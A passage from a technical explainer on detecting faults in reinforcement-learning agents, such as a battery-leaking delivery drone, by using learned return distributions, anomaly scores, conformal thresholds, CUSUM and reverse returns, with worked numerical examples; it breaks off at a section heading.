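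A monitoring engineer can then request the 0.5, 0.99 or 0.9995 quantile from the same network. Dabney and colleagues explain that accuracy now depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than the number of outputs. The extreme levels are still the hardest to learn, because only one random level in a thousand lies above 0.999 and few observed transitions contain information about returns that rare. The network will always output a value for the 0.9995 quantile, but that value may be mostly extrapolated from lower levels.

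### What each representation gives a detector

Researchers developed all three methods to make agents play better, and the agents in the main experiments still chose actions by mean predicted return. A detector needs the rest of the distribution, so what each representation leaves out matters for detection.

C51 outputs probabilities directly, so an observed return near an atom with almost no predicted probability is immediate evidence of an anomaly. The drone is an ideal case because, with 51 atoms spaced one percentage point apart from 0% to 50% of the battery, every total falls exactly on an atom and the projection adds no error. The leaky drone's impossible total of 3% would have its own atom, with a probability near zero. If the atoms were two points apart, the projection would divide the probability of the common 1% trips between the atoms at 0% and 2%. The total of 3% would then lie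 between two atoms with substantial probability, and the detector would miss it. Few real signals fit the atoms as neatly as the drone's battery use, and even when they do, a γ below 1 would put most of the shifted values between atoms.

C51 is also limited by its fixed range, because it moves any probability beyond the last atom back onto that atom. If the reward in the three-atom example were 3 instead of 1, the highest new position would be 12, and moving it back to 10 would lower the mean from 7.95 to 7.35. After training, the last atom stands for "10 or more," so returns of 11 and 40 are both counted as 10. This is a problem if healthy returns sometimes leave the range, but if they never do, any return outside it is already an anomaly. Widening the range avoids the problem but spaces the same number of atoms farther apart. Choosing a range is especially awkward for a robot that monitors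 many GVFs, because battery use, motor current and temperature each need a suitable one.

Quantiles adapt to the scale of the returns in each state. In the corridor, where returns vary little, they lie close together, and in the lobby they spread out. But N quantiles contain no information about levels below 1/(2N) or above 1 − 1/(2N). With N = 20, that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The highest of 20 correct quantiles for the drone at L1 is 16% of the battery, and about 2.3% of healthy trips use more. At a hundred trips a day, an alarm above that value would go off more than twice a day. To make false alarms rarer, the detector would have to guess how the tail continues, because a trip that uses 18% and one that uses 60% are both above the last quantile. To reach a level of one in a thousand at each end, it would need 500 quantiles and enough data to estimate the outermost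 ones.

Quantiles also make gaps in the return distribution harder to use for detecting anomalies. The leaky drone's 3% lies between one quantile at 1% and the next at 4%, near the middle of the distribution. A detector that measures only a return's distance from the middle would classify it as normal. To detect the gap, the detector must first convert the spacing between quantiles into a probability density.

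The two representations can therefore misestimate the spread in opposite directions. Dabney and colleagues describe C51 as preserving the mean but overestimating the variance, and an overestimated variance hides anomalies. Quantiles that cut off the tails make the spread look too small, which can cause false alarms. Using more atoms or more quantiles reduces these errors. C51 seems better when the engineer knows the range and cares about impossible values, while quantiles suit a signal whose scale is unknown or varies greatly between states.

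### Fitting observed returns directly

Bootstrapping is optional if the agent can wait until a run ends, because it can then compute the actual return from every step and train the network on that. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did this for a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's value function, a separate network with 670 million parameters that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs probabilities for 201 bins. The reward is −1 for each step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. The return in a successful run is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The researchers scaled each task's returns to between −1 and 0, according to the task's maximum length. If the bins divide this range evenly, each covers about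 one second of a task with a 200-second limit.

For every moment of every recorded run, the training procedure puts the observed return into its bin and minimizes the cross-entropy. This is C51's last step without the shrinking, shifting and repeated projection, so rounding to a bin happens only once and the artificial variance doesn't build up. The network's mistakes about later states also can't spread to earlier ones. Amin and colleagues concede that a bootstrapped method could in principle do better, but they found this approach simple and highly reliable.

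The drawback is that the network can learn about rare totals only from runs in which they occurred, whereas with bootstrapping it could also learn about them from ordinary moves.

The training data also determine what counts as normal. Physical Intelligence trained its value function first on human demonstrations and then on a mixture of demonstrations and runs from deployed robots, some of which included corrections by a human operator. The learned distribution therefore describes a mixture of people and successive policies. Suppose the newest policy always folds a shirt in 60 to 80 seconds, but some human demonstrations in the data took 150. If a jammed gripper slowed the robot to 150 seconds, the result would still fall within the predicted distribution. Failed runs in the data have a similar effect because they make failure an expected outcome. For anomaly detection, it would be better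 to fit the final network only to healthy runs of the policy in use.

Amin and colleagues used the mean of the distribution to estimate how well the task was going, and changes in that mean to judge which actions had helped. In an example they show, the mean drops at visible mistakes. This is useful for monitoring progress, but it ignores the remaining information in the 201 bins, and they did not use the distribution for detection. Still, their model shows that a large robot-learning system can already contain a learned return distribution, trained partly on the system's own deployment data. A detector might be able to use that distribution with little extra overhead.

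### Histograms that are not return distributions

A network whose output looks like a histogram of returns may not have learned the return distribution. HL-Gauss (Gaussian histogram loss), a popular training method, uses bins only because neural networks often learn classification more easily than regression. It takes the ordinary TD target, which is a single number, spreads it over nearby bins in the shape of a normal curve, and trains the network with cross-entropy. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) state in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* that HL-Gauss does not model the distribution of returns.

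Such a histogram could be misleading in the drone example. When the drone leaves L1, the TD target is either 1 + 0 = 1 or 2 + 6 = 8, because the method replaces everything after the first move with its mean. The trained network would therefore show two bumps, at 1% and 8%, each with a width that the designer chose, although a healthy drone never uses exactly 8% of the battery on a trip from L1. An engineer reusing an existing network for detection has to check which targets it was trained on, because the output layer looks the same whichever kind was used.

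Chang and colleagues add a way to learn the two endpoints of the bin range during training. As with C51, a narrow range cuts off extreme values and a wide one makes the bins coarse. Their method penalizes a wide range but requires it to cover nearly all of each target's probability. They tested it with HL-Gauss on simulated control tasks, where it matched a fixed range on most tasks and did better on some. They argue that no single range suits every policy an agent goes through as it learns. That problem matters less for a monitor with a frozen policy, because an engineer can run the policy in healthy conditions, record the returns and choose a range with some room on either side.

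### Distributions without preset bins

Other recent methods replace the bins with a generative model, which turns random noise into possible returns. Alami C. and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a smooth, reversible function whose shape depends on the state and action. Because the function is reversible, a simple formula gives the probability density at any return within the model's range, and a detector could use that density as a score. The function's output lies between 0 and 1, and the network stretches it to a range from −G to G, learning G separately for each state and action. The range therefore adapts but is still bounded. Alami C. and colleagues describe it as unbounded, though they discuss this restriction among the method's limitations. They also report that training is slow and unstable. Because the method replaces certain final rewards with narrow normal curves and smooths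 its targets, it could fill in small gaps between possible returns.

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching. Its network outputs a velocity instead of a return. To sample a return, the algorithm starts with a random number and moves it in small steps, using the velocity the network gives at each point. The final number is the sampled return, and many samples together form the distribution. This design needs no atoms, fixed quantile levels or preset range.

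Flow matching is flexible but can still be inaccurate. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) point out that standard flow matching pairs each random starting number with an arbitrary target return. The same starting number may have a low target in one update and a high target in the next, so the network learns something in between. Their method, FlowIQN, sorts the starting numbers and the targets and pairs them by rank, lowest with lowest. This improved the learned distributions considerably, although C51 was still more accurate in their comparison under a fixed policy.

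FlowIQN underestimates the spread of returns in a random environment, which is a serious weakness for a detector. A recorded transition normally contains only one next state, so FlowIQN sorts only the returns that could follow from that state. Groom and colleagues explain that this happens because the network then averages the quantiles of the different next states.

From L1, half of the drone's transitions lead to the charger, with a total of exactly 1%, and the other half lead to L2, with a total of at least 4%. Even if the L2 distribution were exact, averaging the quantiles at each level would make the lowest predicted total (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5%. The predicted mean would still be 4.5%, but the standard deviation would be 2.2 instead of 4.7. The most common healthy total, 1%, would fall outside the predicted distribution, so a detector would raise a false alarm on half of all healthy trips.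 Ordinary quantile regression avoids this because its loss depends on how often targets fall below an estimate, so it learns the quantiles of the mixture. The problem also doesn't arise when the next state is certain, as it was in Groom and colleagues' robot benchmarks. For uncertain transitions, they suggest sampling several next states for the same state and action, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a physical machine.

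*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these models are largely untested on agents that keep learning online, where the return distribution keeps shifting. A frozen policy avoids that difficulty. But for now, C51 and quantile regression are the simpler starting point for a detector, because they are easier to train and their main errors are well understood.

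## From a return distribution to an alarm

A detector combines the predicted distribution and the observed return into one number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Several scores are in use, and they can mark different returns as unusual even when computed from the same distribution. For a given score, the threshold determines how often a healthy agent sets off the alarm.

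### Scoring an observed return

The tail probability is the probability that a healthy agent gets a return at least as extreme as the observed one, so a small value means the return is unusual. The detector computes it from the cumulative distribution function. For an observed return g, it is Pr(Z ≤ g) if only low returns matter and Pr(Z ≥ g) if only high returns matter, as with battery use. To cover both directions, the detector doubles the smaller of the two probabilities and caps the result at 1.

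Another option is to use the probability density at the observed return, or its probability if returns are discrete. But raw densities are hard to compare between states. In the busy lobby, where healthy returns have a standard deviation of 6, the density is only 0.066 even at the center of the distribution. In the corridor, where the standard deviation is 1, the density falls to 0.066 about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, and only 6% of healthy returns lie farther out. An alarm that fires at or below that density would work tolerably in the corridor but flag every return from the lobby.

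A highest-density region avoids this problem. It is the smallest set of returns with a chosen total probability, such as 99%, and it can have several separate pieces. The matching score is the total probability of all returns that are no more likely than the observed one. If this score is below 1%, the observed return lies outside the 99% region.

Zhang and colleagues use an interval score,

1 − η([G − Δ, G + Δ]),

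where η is the predicted distribution for the current state, G is the observed total and Δ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The score is high when a healthy agent would rarely get a total within Δ of the observed one.

The table compares the scores on two examples: the robot whose return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the randomly wandering drone at L1. In both cases, the detector has the exact distribution.

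| Score | Robot: 0 or 10 (normal) | Robot: 5 (impossible) | Drone: 10% (normal) | Drone: 3% (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided tail probability (low is unusual) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Highest-density score (low is unusual) | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Interval score, Δ = 1 (high is unusual) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Both impossible totals look perfectly ordinary by tail probability, because half of the healthy totals lie on each side of them. The highest-density score catches both. The interval score catches the robot's 5 but not the drone's 3%, because the interval from 2% to 4% includes the common healthy total of 4%, so the impossible trip looks slightly less suspicious than a healthy trip that uses 10%. With Δ = 0.5, the interval score would catch the drone's 3% too. Zhang and colleagues describe Δ as a trade-off, since a larger value reduces false alarms but makes the detector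 less sensitive.

The highest-density score, however, is sensitive to small details of the distribution. If the drone's battery gauge reads one point too high, the most common healthy trip shows up as 2%, which has probability zero. Trips that use 4%, 7% or 10% also show up as impossible totals, and in all, three quarters of healthy trips set off the alarm. Such an error barely changes the tail probability, which therefore seems the safer default. The highest-density score seems better kept for signals that have real gaps and are measured by precise sensors.

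### From quantiles to a full distribution

Quantile regression gives the detector returns at chosen probability levels, but many distributions can have the same values at those levels. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) use the term imputation for choosing one distribution with the learned values. They were concerned with training, but a detector also needs a full distribution to compute a score.

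Quantile methods usually represent the return distribution as N point masses, each with probability 1/N, placed at the learned values. C51 uses the learned probabilities on its atoms. Point masses are adequate for a rough tail probability, since the detector only has to count the quantiles beyond the observed return.

They make the interval score unusable, however, because the score then depends on whether a quantile happens to fall inside the interval. With 20 correct quantiles for the lobby, the highest two lie 8.6 and 11.8 points above the mean. A return 10.2 points above the mean has no quantile within one point, so it gets the maximum score of 1, although about 9% of healthy returns are at least that far from the mean. A return 11.8 points above the mean is rarer but scores only 0.95 because it lands on a quantile.

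Zhang and colleagues replace each point mass with a normal curve centered on the learned value qᵢ:

η̂ = (1/N) Σ N(qᵢ, σ²).

They set σ = 1. The score now changes smoothly with the observed return. For the robot with the unreliable elevator, it is 0.66 for a normal return of 0 or 10 and above 0.9999 for an impossible return of 5.

This repair changes the distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that the result does not necessarily have the learned quantiles, so it isn't strictly an imputation. The curves add σ² to the variance of the point masses. This makes almost no difference in the lobby, but in the corridor it raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.4, enough to hide moderate anomalies. The curves can also fill narrow gaps, such as the drone's gap between 1% and 4%. So σ has to suit the units of the signal and the smallest gap that matters.

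Spreading 1/N of the probability evenly between each pair of neighboring quantiles would leave the learned values unchanged. The density between two neighboring quantiles would then be 1/N divided by the distance between them. With 20 quantiles, the elevator robot's return distribution would have 5% of its probability spread between 0 and 10, and a return of 5 would get an interval score of 0.99. This method still needs an assumption about the distribution beyond the outermost quantiles.

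### Why the interval score is not the probability of an anomaly

The interval score measures the probability that a healthy agent's return would not fall close to the observed one, so it depends heavily on how widely healthy returns vary. Zhang and colleagues report this score as the probability of an anomaly, though it is a different quantity.

With Δ = 1, a return exactly at the center of a normal distribution, the most typical return possible, scores 0.32 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.84 if it is 5. Averaged over all healthy returns, the score is 0.48 for the narrow distribution and 0.89 for the wide one. The healthy drone at L1 averages 0.69.

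No single threshold works for both normal distributions. A cutoff of 0.943 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% when the standard deviation is 1 and 15% when it is 5. This happens because, for small Δ, the interval score is approximately 1 minus the product of 2Δ and the density, so it has the same fault as the raw density.

Tail probabilities don't have this problem. Whatever the width or shape of the distribution, 1% of healthy returns fall in its lowest 1%. An alarm for the lowest 1% would go off below −12.3 in the corridor and below −24.0 in the lobby, with the same false-alarm rate in both places. If returns can take only discrete values, the false-alarm rate can be somewhat lower than 1% but not higher. The highest-density score has the same property.

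All of this assumes that the predicted distribution is right. If the real distribution is normal and the predicted standard deviation is half the real one, a two-sided alarm meant to go off on 1% of healthy runs will go off on 20% of them. If the predicted standard deviation is instead twice the real one, the alarm will go off on about one healthy run in four million and miss moderate faults. Such errors are a practical concern, since Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, found that learned return distributions often imply differences in risk that do not exist in the environment.

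Even a correct tail probability is not the probability of a fault. That requires Bayes' rule:

Pr(fault | g) = π f₁(g) / [π f₁(g) + (1 − π) f₀(g)].

Here π is the prior probability of a fault, f₀(g) is the probability of the observed return for a healthy agent, and f₁(g) is its probability for a faulty one. The return distribution supplies only f₀. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a more formal method would need prior probabilities, which they say they omitted because the values depend on the application.

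In the drone example, suppose one drone in 10,000 has the leak. A trip from L1 that uses 1% of the battery has probability 1/2 for a healthy drone and about 1/4 for a leaky one, so it lowers the probability of a leak to about 1 in 20,000. A trip that uses 3% has probability zero for a healthy drone, so the leak is certain if it is the only fault considered. In practice an engineer seldom knows f₁, because knowing it would take a model of every possible fault.

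### How many alarms are real

Bayes' rule also gives the share of alarms that point to a real fault. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and the detector catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, there are 100 faults and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 checks are healthy and produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of real alarms is

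90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, although the detector's error rates would look respectable in most published comparisons. Catching all 100 faults would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. A hundred false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if the drone only runs a ten-second self-test, but not if a person has to collect it from a roof. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false positives cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

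Checking again is often easier than building a better detector. If the alarm needs two detections in a row and the errors are independent, a persistent fault sets it off 81% of the time and a healthy agent sets it off 1 time in 10,000. About 45% of alarms are then real. Requiring three in a row raises that to almost 99% but lowers the detection rate to 73%. All these figures assume independent errors, which are difficult to achieve with returns from the same run.

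### Setting the threshold on healthy runs

Conformal calibration lets an engineer control the false-alarm rate without assuming the predicted distribution is accurate. It sets the threshold by comparing each new score with the scores of healthy runs not used in training.

Let higher scores mean more unusual returns. (For a tail probability, the engineer can use 1 minus its value.) The detector computes scores for n held-out healthy runs. When a new run comes in, its conformal p-value is

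p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the engineer is willing to accept. With 999 held-out runs and α = 1%, a new run sets off the alarm if no more than nine of the held-out scores are as high as its own.

The guarantee holds because a healthy new run is one more run of the same kind, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The probability that it lands in the top ten is therefore 1%, or less if there are ties. This argument doesn't require a good score or a correct distribution. A score unrelated to faults would also produce 1% false alarms, but it would detect only 1% of faults.

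In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of held-out runs. An engineer normally keeps using one set. With 999 runs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the real rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 runs, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that it is 3% or higher. Bates and colleagues also developed stricter p-values that are valid for any chosen share of such sets, such as 95%, but detect fewer anomalies.

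The number of healthy runs also limits how rare the false alarms can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11,000 requires at least 10,999 held-out runs. Collecting that many is feasible in a simulator but probably not on a physical robot.

For an operator who checks many agents at once, Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by requiring stronger evidence when few agents look suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid on average for conformal p-values, but it needs very small p-values to detect rare faults. If an operator checks 1,000 drones a night and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, a single faulty drone is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0001 or less, which again requires about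 10,000 held-out runs.

Another limitation is that the false-alarm rate is an average over states. Suppose a robot starts equally often from the corridor and the lobby, and its score is the distance from the expected return. Conformal calibration at 1% would put the cutoff at 14 points. The lobby would have a false-alarm rate of 2% and produce nearly all the false alarms, while a return from the corridor would need to be 14 standard deviations from its mean to set off the alarm. If the score were instead a tail probability from a reasonable learned distribution, both places would have a rate close to 1%. The learned distribution and the calibration are therefore useful together, because the distribution makes scores comparable between states and the calibration corrects the distribution's overall errors.

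### When healthy runs are not interchangeable

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under identical conditions satisfy this, but returns from consecutive steps of one run don't, nor do summer calibration flights followed by winter deliveries. In the delivery example, a conformal detector can't distinguish a difference caused by a fault from one caused by cold weather.

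*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) addresses such shifts by weighting the earlier scores when setting the threshold. This can keep the false-alarm rate steady as conditions change. But if recent scores count most, a slowly worsening motor can raise the threshold along with its own scores, so the fault may go undetected. A fixed threshold based on known healthy runs avoids this problem but causes more false alarms when harmless conditions change.

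The simplest way to keep runs exchangeable is to use one return per run, measured from the same kind of starting point. This leaves most of the data unused, and some agents never finish a run.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, developed a method for agents that run indefinitely. The full return is then never available, so they construct a pseudo-return from k observed rewards and a random draw Z̃ from the learned return distribution at the state reached after k steps:

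G̃ₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏZ̃(Sₜ₊ₖ).

Their score is the distance between the pseudo-return and the expected return. They sample steps at random from the held-out data to reduce the dependence between neighboring steps. They also sample more often from states that are common at test time, to correct for the different mix of states in the held-out data. They repeat this 50 or 100 times and keep the return values that fall within enough of the resulting intervals.

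Gan and colleagues tested the method with intervals meant to contain the real return 90% of the time. In a simple two-state problem with γ = 0.8, the intervals contained it 87% of the time with k = 1 and 94% with k = 8. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained it too rarely. The longer pseudo-returns also widened the intervals from an average length of 7.8 to 9.5, and Gan and colleagues found that k = 2 or 3 gave a good balance between coverage and width.

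The choice of k matters because the pseudo-return partly tests the learned distribution against itself. The random draw has a weight of 0.8 at k = 1 and 0.17 at k = 8. In the paper's theory, a wrong learned distribution can reduce accuracy less as k grows. The guarantee holds in the limit of a large calibration set and assumes that the returns have a bounded density, which excludes discrete returns such as the drone's battery use.

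If an alarm went off whenever a return fell outside the interval, 87% coverage would mean 13% false alarms instead of 10%. That error is modest, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform at the much lower false-alarm rates most monitors need. Gan and colleagues designed the method to evaluate policies and did not test it on faults. Their intervals also have nearly the same width in every state, because the score is a plain distance, so an alarm based on them would allow about the same deviation in the corridor as in the lobby. Gan and colleagues mention that more refined scores would fit into the same framework, and a detector should use one.

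The method can also use data from a different policy, which would help an engineer who has just updated an agent and has few healthy runs of the new version. It weights each stretch of k steps by the new policy's probability of choosing those actions divided by the old policy's. Each weight is a product of per-step ratios, so the weights become unreliable when k is large or the policies differ greatly.

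### Adding up weak evidence

A worn motor stays worn, so a detector doesn't have to decide from a single return. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to accumulate evidence, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Mittag and colleagues give the formula as

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the monitored number, ν is its healthy mean, and k is a slack term that is unrelated to the k in the pseudo-return. The detector raises an alarm when gₜ exceeds a threshold. Because of the slack, the sum tends to drift down while the agent is healthy. The maximum keeps it from going below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

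For the drone's trips from L1, the healthy mean is 4.5% and the mean with the leaky engine is 7.5%. With a slack of 1.5, half the difference, each trip adds its battery use minus 6 to the sum. If four trips use 8%, 3%, 12% and 7%, the sum goes to 2, 0, 6 and 7. On average, the sum rises by 1.5 per trip for a leaky drone. For a healthy one, it falls by 1.5 per trip unless it is already near zero. With a threshold of 60, a healthy drone would raise a false alarm roughly once in 5,000 trips, and a leaky one would raise an alarm after about 37 trips on average. A single healthy trip that uses 31% adds 25, so it can't set off the alarm by itself.

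CUSUM suits lasting changes. Mittag and colleagues note that it may be less effective for brief anomalies, because the sum soon falls again once they end. The slack also has to suit the size of the change. If a smaller leak raised the mean by only 1 point, the sum would still tend to drift down, and the alarm would come late or not at all.

The return distribution puts evidence from different states on one scale. If the tail probability p is correct and the returns vary continuously, −ln p has a mean of 1 in every state during healthy operation. A return at the 1% level contributes 4.6 whether it comes from the corridor or the lobby. The detector can therefore add these values across states in one CUSUM, which would make no sense with raw distances.

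Conformal p-values need more care in such a sum because they depend on one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this dependence arises because the detector computes them all from the same held-out runs. If those runs happen to have unusually low scores, every later p-value will tend to be too small, and the errors add up instead of canceling. Bates and colleagues calculated this effect for Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over a batch of checks. With three times as many checks as held-out runs, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. As the number of checks grows further, the rate approaches 50%.

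### Why overlapping returns are poor evidence

A monitor can compute a return for every time step, but neighboring returns share almost all their rewards, so each new return adds little evidence. If the rewards are independent and equally variable, the correlation between returns k steps apart is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the correlation is still 0.37 at 100 steps and falls below 0.05 only after about 300.

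With γ = 0.99, one reward that is a point too low reduces the returns from all earlier steps in a long run by a total of almost 100 points. For estimating a mean, 1,000 consecutive returns of this kind give about as much information as five independent ones. A CUSUM that treats them as independent will raise far too many false alarms because it counts the same low rewards repeatedly.

Returns that don't overlap share no rewards, but the rewards themselves may be correlated. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded 10,000 runs of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-dimensional running robot. The correlations between the agent's rewards lasted for hundreds of steps and changed during a run. Standard CUSUM theory assumes independent observations, so its usual threshold formulas don't apply to such data.

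### Testing rewards for deterioration

Greenberg and Mannor developed a test that uses the rewards of a fixed agent instead of its returns. They treat each episode, a run of T steps, as a list of T rewards. They assume that episodes are independent of each other, but allow any dependence between rewards within an episode. They estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ from recorded healthy episodes. Σ describes how much the reward at each step varies and how rewards at different steps vary together.

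Their basic statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards X, with weights

W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where 1 is a column of ones. A low sum indicates deterioration. If the rewards are independent, each weight is 1 divided by the variance at that step, so noisy steps count less. If they are correlated, the formula also allows for the information that they share.

Weighting the rewards can make a fault much easier to detect. For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the shift is only 0.2 standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the weighted sum shifts by about one standard deviation. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to provide equally strong evidence.

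Greenberg and Mannor proved that no test is more powerful than a weighted sum of the rewards at the same false-alarm rate if the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them equally. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the weighted sum is still at least as good as the plain average when there are many episodes. For faults that affect only part of an episode, they added a version that concentrates on the steps with the worst results.

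The alarm threshold also has to account for repeated testing. In the HalfCheetah experiments, the monitor ran 40 checks per episode over 50 episodes, or 2,000 in all, so even a small error rate per check would make a false alarm nearly certain. To set the threshold, BFAR draws whole healthy episodes at random, which preserves the correlations within each one, and joins them into a long artificial record. It runs the complete monitoring procedure on this record, notes the most suspicious result, and repeats the process many times. The threshold is the level that only 5% of these records cross. On new healthy runs, the false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%.

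An engineer could use the same procedure with any score in place of the reward tests, including tail probabilities from a learned return distribution. The procedure would handle both overlapping returns and repeated checks, provided the agent's work divides into independent episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor compared their tests with three standard ones: the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which detects a change in several means at once. They used a pendulum that the agent has to keep upright, a simulated walking humanoid and HalfCheetah. All tests had the same 5% limit on false alarms. When the researchers increased the penalty for using the motors, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests rarely did. In the pendulum task, the plain mean missed the change even when the penalty tripled.

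The pendulum result occurred because the variance of the reward differed between time steps by a factor of up to 100,000. The noisiest steps dominated the plain mean and hid small but consistent losses at other steps. In some HalfCheetah tests, the standard methods did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

This is a reason for caution about detectors that use returns, because an episode's undiscounted return is its plain mean reward multiplied by the number of steps. A score computed from that total cannot identify which rewards were unusual. Even a perfect return distribution, which would give the correct probability of the total, could therefore miss a fault that is obvious in the individual rewards.

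The weighted test can also miss losses. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum, some rewards fell, but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly and hid the loss. Running the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial-deterioration test side by side gave reasonable results in every scenario, but slightly reduced sensitivity. The changes in motor penalty were also favorable cases, because they act directly on the reward and affect much of the episode. All of these tests need a recorded reward at every step and enough healthy episodes to estimate the covariances. About 300 episodes were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

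## Reverse returns: checking what an agent has already accumulated

A return includes rewards that the agent has yet to receive, so a monitor has to wait before scoring it, and the length of the wait depends on the discount factor. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, trained a robot to make about two thousand predictions at timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. At ten steps a second, a timescale of 8 seconds means γ = 0.9875, and the robot needs about 37 seconds to collect 99% of the return's weight. At γ = 0.8, it needs about 2 seconds.

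Waiting 37 seconds for a complete return may be too long when a drone's motor is failing. Greenberg and Mannor similarly object to tests that need complete episodes, because a monitor should often catch a critical failure before the episode ends. The monitor also needs memory to store each prediction until its return is complete. At ten steps a second, it would hold about 370 predictions for each signal.

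The monitor can instead cut the return off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that never stops would otherwise need infinitely long simulation runs, so *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) cuts its simulated returns off and bounds the resulting error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, leaving out the rewards after the first 100 steps can change the return by up to about 37. An engineer can avoid comparing a shortened return with a prediction of the full one by training the predictor on shortened returns, but these leave out effects that appear after the cutoff.

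Bootstrapping fills in the missing part of the return with the predictor's own estimate, so the monitor can check after a single step. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes bootstrapping as a common way to reduce variance by accepting more bias. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) uses this kind of check on a robot during deployment. It compares an earlier value estimate with the rewards since then plus the current estimate. For example, if the robot reaches for a protrusion that looks like a handle but fails to grip it, the earlier estimate was too high, and the robot tries another strategy.

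Like pseudo-returns, this method has the drawback of checking the predictor partly against its own estimates. When the leaky drone reaches L2, the learned value of L2 is still that of a drone with a healthy engine, so the only evidence of the leak is the extra battery use on the move just made. If a fault takes the agent to an unfamiliar state, the estimate there may also be wrong.

### Adding up the past

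Zhang and colleagues avoid the wait by predicting a total that the agent already has. They define the reverse return as

Ḡₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁)Ḡₜ₋₁, with Ḡ₀ = 0.

A reverse return is the latest reward plus the discount factor γ times the previous reverse return. Here γ depends on the state the agent has just left, and it reduces the weight of past rewards instead of future ones. For the microdrone, γ is again 0 at the charger and 1 elsewhere, so the reverse return is the battery used since the last charge.

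Suppose the drone leaves the charger for L3, continues to L2, goes back to L3, and then returns through L2 and L1 to the charger. Its moves use 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1% of the battery, so the reverse return after each move is 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the next move uses 1%, the new total is 1 + 0 × 7 = 1. The drone only has to store the latest total, however long it has been flying.

Zhang and colleagues imagine an owner who leaves the drone running for several weeks, then finds it at L1 and can compare its battery level with the level expected there. A full log would allow a more accurate check, but it would grow throughout the trip, so they recommend reverse returns mainly for devices with little memory.

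An ordinary GVF can't easily answer the owner's question. If the prediction starts at the charger and stops when the drone reaches L1, it can include battery used before the last charge. For example, if the drone flies from the charger to L3, back to the charger, and then to L1, the GVF counts 1 + 2 + 2 = 5%, although the drone has used only 2% since its last charge. To correct this, the reward for reaching the charger would have to cancel all the earlier battery use, which differs from trip to trip. Adding the battery level to the state would solve the problem, but it would make the state space much larger and complicate off-policy learning.

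A detector based on reverse returns should also leave the battery level out of its input. If the input includes a reading of 93%, the detector can calculate that the drone has used 7%, whether or not the engine leaks, so the prediction would always match the observation. Engineers can easily overlook this when they reuse the agent's own network, because many agents receive their battery level as part of the state.

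A fault still takes time to show up fully in the reverse return. With γ = 0.99, a fault that reduces the reward by one point per step eventually lowers the reverse return by 100 points, but only half of that drop appears within 69 steps. An ordinary return that started at the same moment as the fault would accumulate the loss just as fast. The advantage of the reverse return is that a complete total is available at every step, so there is no need to choose when to start counting.

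### What the drone should have used

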